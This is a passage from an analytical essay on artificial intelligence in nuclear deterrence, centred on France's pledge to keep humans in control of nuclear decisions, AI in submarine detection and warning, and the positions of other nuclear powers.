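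Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study and later wrote the book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, argues that AI matters even if retaliatory forces stay hidden. A hidden submarine still depends on a leader who understands what is happening and a network that can deliver the order, and AI could affect either one without locating the submarine.

### Oceans, decoys and the defender's own AI

Submarines are harder to expose than truck-mounted missiles because seawater blocks most of the signals that surveillance relies on. Light and radar waves do not travel far through it. Sound does, but layers of different temperature and salinity bend it, and ships, waves and animals add noise. AI can pick a faint pattern out of that noise only if the submarine's sound reaches the microphone.

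New sensors might overcome some of these limits. According to the Ministère des Armées' *La maîtrise des fonds marins*, Russia and China want seabed listening networks, and fibre-optic cables could do the same job. The document also mentions NATO's interest in detecting submarines through chemical and radioactive traces, lasers that reflect off the hull, and movements of the water's surface. A submarine built to be quiet might still leave such traces, and every boat of the same class might leave the same ones. Underwater drones could carry some of these sensors, but Ifri (2026) judges that the move from automated to truly autonomous underwater vehicles is only beginning, and expects it to depend heavily on AI.

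Searching an ocean for submarines also produces false alarms, as missile warning does. If software examined 100,000 patches of sea with one submarine among them, and wrongly flagged one empty patch in 1,000, it would report about 100 false contacts and at most one real one. Ships or aircraft would have to check them all while the submarine moved on. Better software would reduce the number of false contacts, but decoys that imitate a submarine's noise would increase it. On land, dummy launchers, tunnels and radio silence similarly make mobile missiles harder to find.

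Navies also protect the waters that their submarines use. Theatrum Belli's *SNLE russes* describes how Russia keeps its missile submarines in defended "bastions", where complex currents and acoustics help conceal them. French submarines are most exposed near Brest, because every adversary knows that patrols begin there and could try to track a submarine as it leaves. Attack submarines, frigates, patrol aircraft and minehunters help protect the departing submarine, according to the Ministère des Armées, and Fayet adds that underwater drones could help clear the channel. A long overhaul every ten years restores some of the quietness that a submarine loses with wear and helps it stay ahead of improving detectors.

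The defender can use AI too, and it has better data. The French navy knows where its own submarines have been, so it can run detection software on recordings of them, find out what gave a submarine away and fix it. A rival has to train its software on a few uncertain recordings of French submarines. This advantage supports Réal's warning that a nuclear power that refuses AI, even in functions unrelated to nuclear weapons, could weaken its deterrent.

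## The French position that humans decide on nuclear use

Réal wanted France to use AI widely in its armed forces, but he ruled out giving AI a nuclear mission. French officials likewise insist that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons. They have said much less about how far AI may shape the information a president would use to make that decision.

### What France has promised

France made its main international pledge on 29 July 2022, in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Together with the United States and the United Kingdom, it promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Fayet presents the text as a proposal for all five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, which also include Russia and China. In the passage Shanahan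 quotes, the three governments describe the promise as their own long-standing policy.

The word "informing" makes the pledge broad, because it could cover warning and intelligence as well as the order to fire. But the three governments did not list the critical actions, and Shanahan points out that AI does not appear in their text. The conference as a whole did not adopt the pledge. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Hautecouverture says the parties were ready to agree on a final document at the end of the conference, but Russia opposed it. France has since endorsed a 2024 blueprint from an international summit on military AI, which includes human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. According to Su and colleagues, the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan endorsed it too.

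The doctrinal rule comes from a 2019 article by Réal, a general, which binds France less than a presidential speech would. Réal wrote that French doctrine cannot accept an on-board AI that carries out a whole nuclear mission without human supervision, whatever other powers do. He added that if the command system were also autonomous, nobody could be sure that the whole would work reliably. Fayet says Réal took this conclusion from a report by the defence ministry's ethics committee, but the committee began work only in January 2020, after his article, so it is more likely his own reading of the doctrine.

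The rule is also narrow enough to allow AI that helps a Rafale crew evade air defences on the way to a nuclear strike. Fayet expects AI in conventional systems to make nuclear missions more effective. She notes that none of the autonomous weapons France is developing will carry nuclear weapons, although some drones may escort the bombers.

French policy on conventional weapons follows the same principle. Answering a question about lethal autonomous weapons in February 2026, Catherine Calothy, a senior foreign ministry official, told deputies that France wants to keep a "human in the loop", so that a human always makes the final decision. She also said that France would not unilaterally give up developments important to its security.

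### Why the promise suits France

The most basic reason is presidential authority, since a machine that could launch by itself would break the rule that the president's order, and no other, takes effect. Rocha's *Les systèmes de commandement, contrôle et communications nucléaires (NC3)* (2024) describes French forces as under the "assertive control" of the head of state. Fayet adds that *contrôle gouvernemental*, the French system of checks on the nuclear forces, necessarily implies human supervision. In April 2026 Maitre told deputies that joint exercises with allies would not blur who decides, because France has explicitly excluded any delegation of the decision. She was referring to allies, but the same principle rules out delegating the decision to software.

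Concentrating authority in one person creates a temptation to automate retaliation, because an enemy might try to prevent it by killing the president. A machine that retaliated by itself would defeat that plan. Fayet calls this use of AI extremely theoretical, and unthinkable in France. Rocha's requirements for NC3 offer another answer. Permanent command, several independent ways to transmit an order, and infrastructure that withstands attack would allow a surviving authority to decide later, and a submarine at sea can wait for that decision. A state that relied on launch on warning would have far less time to find someone to decide.

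The same reasoning supports Chiva's view that rivals' use of AI in early warning does not undermine French deterrence. A rival that detects French missiles sooner may protect more of its leaders, but it still suffers the strike. However, a rival's software could still falsely report a French attack, and France's own caution offers no protection against that mistake.

French officials also argue on practical grounds for keeping machines out of the decision, because an algorithm depends on proper training and correctly labelled data. Fayet reports that, on this basis, they separate strategic tasks such as deterrence, which humans must perform, from tasks in which AI can help.

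### What the FRS researchers told parliament

Asked by a deputy about lethal autonomous weapons on 18 February 2026, Hautecouverture said that no autonomous strategic system exists today and that the question of automation goes back to the 1970s and 1980s. He advised the deputies to compare announcements with strategic realities, with China particularly in mind. He called the French and British systems extremely orthodox and described an almost visceral distrust of autonomous technology among weapons engineers, who worry about how it could affect the credibility of deterrence.

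Hautecouverture's account is useful testimony about a professional culture, but that culture is not binding and can change with a new generation of engineers. His first claim depends on what counts as autonomous. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo, would have to find its own way across an ocean even if a person had ordered the launch. He did not discuss AI that analyses warning data or advises a leader.

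On 1 April 2026, Maitre told the committee that states' pledges of human control cannot be verified but show a strong will to establish a norm. She considered the joint statement by the United States and China especially notable because China is usually reluctant to accept any arms control or strategic restraint.

Zajec, the strategy professor who testified beside her and does not work for the FRS, gave the most direct warning about information. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he asked how to stop software from "pre-structuring" decisions before people have judged an adversary's intentions and the political consequences. He borrowed the idea of "wormhole escalation" from the American researcher Rebecca Hersman, in which a crisis can jump suddenly between areas that used to be separate, for example from a cyberattack to a nuclear alert, rather than escalating one step at a time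 as in the older model. Zajec recommended clearer signals, stronger diplomatic channels and better knowledge of adversaries.

### The order and the information behind it

A president with sole authority over the order can still depend on AI for almost everything he or she knows about the crisis, and the AI can therefore do much to determine the president's decision. Suppose 10,000 intelligence reports arrive overnight and software selects 20 for the president's advisers. If the software ranks the one reassuring report twenty-first, neither the president nor the advisers will know it exists.

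According to Shanahan, American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which help show how much of it goes beyond the order to use nuclear weapons.

| Function | What it involves | What AI could influence, even if only the president decides |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, maintaining and supplying the forces | Which forces are ready |
| Planning | Preparing and revising plans for nuclear use | Which options exist |
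| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, targets and events | What the president believes is happening |
| Decision-making | Reviewing the situation, consulting and deciding | How advisers summarise and rank the options |
| Force direction | Carrying out the decision | Whether the order arrives correctly and on time |

A promise that a human will give the order covers only part of the fourth row. The 2022 pledge covers more, since "informing" a decision includes monitoring and probably planning. Its scope depends on which actions are "critical", and Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that no state had fully defined them. A government could therefore let an AI model classify a missile launch, have an officer read out the result, and still say that humans were in control.

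The long debate on autonomous conventional weapons offers a more demanding standard. Su and colleagues draw on a 2024 UN report that summarises what states think human operators need. Operators must know enough about the system and the situation to comply with international law. They must be able to exercise judgement, change the system's mission, interrupt the system or switch it off, and limit its tasks, targets, area and duration.

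Only some of these abilities carry over to nuclear decisions. Switching off a system can stop a drone, but it cannot correct a mistaken belief a president has already formed. For warning and advice, it matters most that people understand the system and have time to question it. Shanahan therefore wants national leaders to understand what part AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive.

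French documents on military AI contain some of these safeguards, though none was written specifically for nuclear forces. In January 2025 the defence ethics committee called for clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever functions an AI system performs. Such chains would establish who answers for a decision, but not whether that person understood the information behind it. Fayet reports a more useful requirement, that users must remain able to criticise what an AI system proposes. The armed forces must check this ability when they design the system and when they train people to use it. They must also keep a minimum ability to operate without AI as a last resort.

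This protection is limited because, in Fayet's summary, people should keep examining the AI's proposals critically for as long as the pace of operations allows. The pace is likely to be fastest in a nuclear crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm. France's ability to wait therefore matters for the quality of its information as well as for the survival of its forces.

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a paper for the European Leadership Network, notes that nuclear states have used AI in their NC3 since the Cold War, including programs that follow explicit rules. Whether such programs count as AI may partly explain why Chiva said that France's rivals already used it, while Shanahan saw no state intending to put it directly into its NC3. Saltini worries more about deep learning, in which a model learns from data and people cannot easily trace how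 it reaches an answer. She proposes that the five NPT nuclear states suspend the integration of high-risk models into NC3, using a scoring system to identify them.

France may also already use AI in certifying that its nuclear weapons work. It no longer tests them and relies instead on mathematical modelling, through a programme called Simulation, which Fayet thinks probably uses AI-enabled tools. Shanahan sees little risk in using AI for warhead design and safety, and an error there would not send a false warning of attack. But it could mislead a president about whether the weapons would work, and it is unclear whether the 2022 pledge covers such calculations.

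### How a rival could exploit doubt

Réal worried that a rival's boasts about automated weapons could make France hold back. Normally, a government considering a limited action asks whether the other side's leader would really risk a nuclear war over it. If a machine might respond automatically, that leader's caution is no longer reassuring. Réal called the resulting French restraint "auto-dissuasion", or self-deterrence. It could occur even if the rival had automated nothing, as long as France misjudged the rival's rules of engagement or how much it had delegated to AI.

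France could lose the option of giving the single nuclear warning in its doctrine. The warning can work only if someone on the other side recognises it as a warning and stops. A French president who thought the other side's software would treat it as the start of a full attack might not dare to use it.

The bluff is dangerous for the rival too, because convincing others that its weapons could fire by themselves gives them a reason to destroy those weapons early in a crisis. Hautecouverture's advice to compare announcements with reality is a sensible defence, but it requires good intelligence about systems that states keep secret.

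French deterrence also uses ambiguity, and Maitre reminded the deputies that France deliberately leaves the limits of its vital interests vague. But France is very clear about who decides on nuclear use, and its 2022 pledge commits it to leaving that decision to a human. It has thus given up a form of ambiguity that a less scrupulous rival could still use, since nobody can verify the rival's pledges.

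### The charge of silence

Both opponents and supporters of more work on deterrence have criticized France for avoiding the subject. Initiatives pour le désarmement nucléaire, a French disarmament group, complained that an Ifri report on military AI did not cover nuclear deterrence. Fayet, who works at Ifri, relays the complaint and adds that the lack of debate can look like an attempt to hide the danger of nuclear weapons. She herself argues that such a "prudish" approach can only do harm in the long term.

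Officials have good reason to be cautious. If they described where AI enters the chain of command, an attacker would know what to corrupt. Public discussion of possible errors could also make an adversary doubt that the president's order would get through.

Maitre described a similar silence at the April hearing. For a long time French military leaders did not say publicly that nuclear deterrence needs strong conventional forces, because they feared that talk of a major conventional war would make the nuclear threat less credible. They became more open as nuclear-armed states such as Russia and Israel came under heavy conventional attack. The example suggests that France can change what it discusses publicly without abandoning its doctrine.

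Secrecy is a good reason to withhold a system's design but a weaker one to withhold the rules for using it. Asked about nuclear command in 2025, the British defence ministry told parliament that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive applications. In 2022, the United States reviewed the safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. France could announce similar work, or say which tasks AI may never perform, without helping an attacker.

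### What the other nuclear powers have said

All five NPT nuclear states stress human oversight, but Saltini doubts that they all mean the same thing by it. They also all see value in using AI to detect threats and support decisions.

The United States has the most explicit national rule. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. For conventional weapons, the United States requires only appropriate human judgement. General Anthony Cotton, who then led the US nuclear command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to human authority. The command could keep both promises, but faster decisions leave people less time to question the software.

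China accepted a narrower principle when Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024. The two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that the risks of AI need to be considered carefully. Their statement is not binding and does not cover the information on which the decision is based.

Russia has not stated a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its land-based missile force, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology had not been fully studied. Russia could revise that judgement as AI improves, whereas the French rule rests on political authority, which better software would not change.

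Britain shares France's 2022 pledge and has been more open than France about the dangers. Its defence AI strategy warns of escalation "at machine speed". For conventional weapons, it takes the view that the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

Some states without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control. Su and colleagues report that these states worry the principle could make a nuclear strike seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it. The United States dropped the principle from a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other states' support. The objection is a good reason not to treat human control as a sufficient safeguard, though it does not make an automated launch any more acceptable.

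Verification is the harder problem, since nuclear states are unlikely to let an inspector examine their software. Serge Sur, a law professor who testified alongside Hautecouverture in February, dismissed China's no-first-use policy as worthless because it is only a declaration, and a sceptic could say the same of human-control pledges. Hautecouverture, speaking of arms control in general, wants France and Britain to open a strategic dialogue with China, perhaps within the NPT. That dialogue could take up Fayet's proposal for a statement by the five NPT nuclear states on keeping humans in the loop, backed by better crisis communications. To improve on the 2022 paper, the five would have to name the critical actions and, first of all, specify who or what may declare that an attack is under way.
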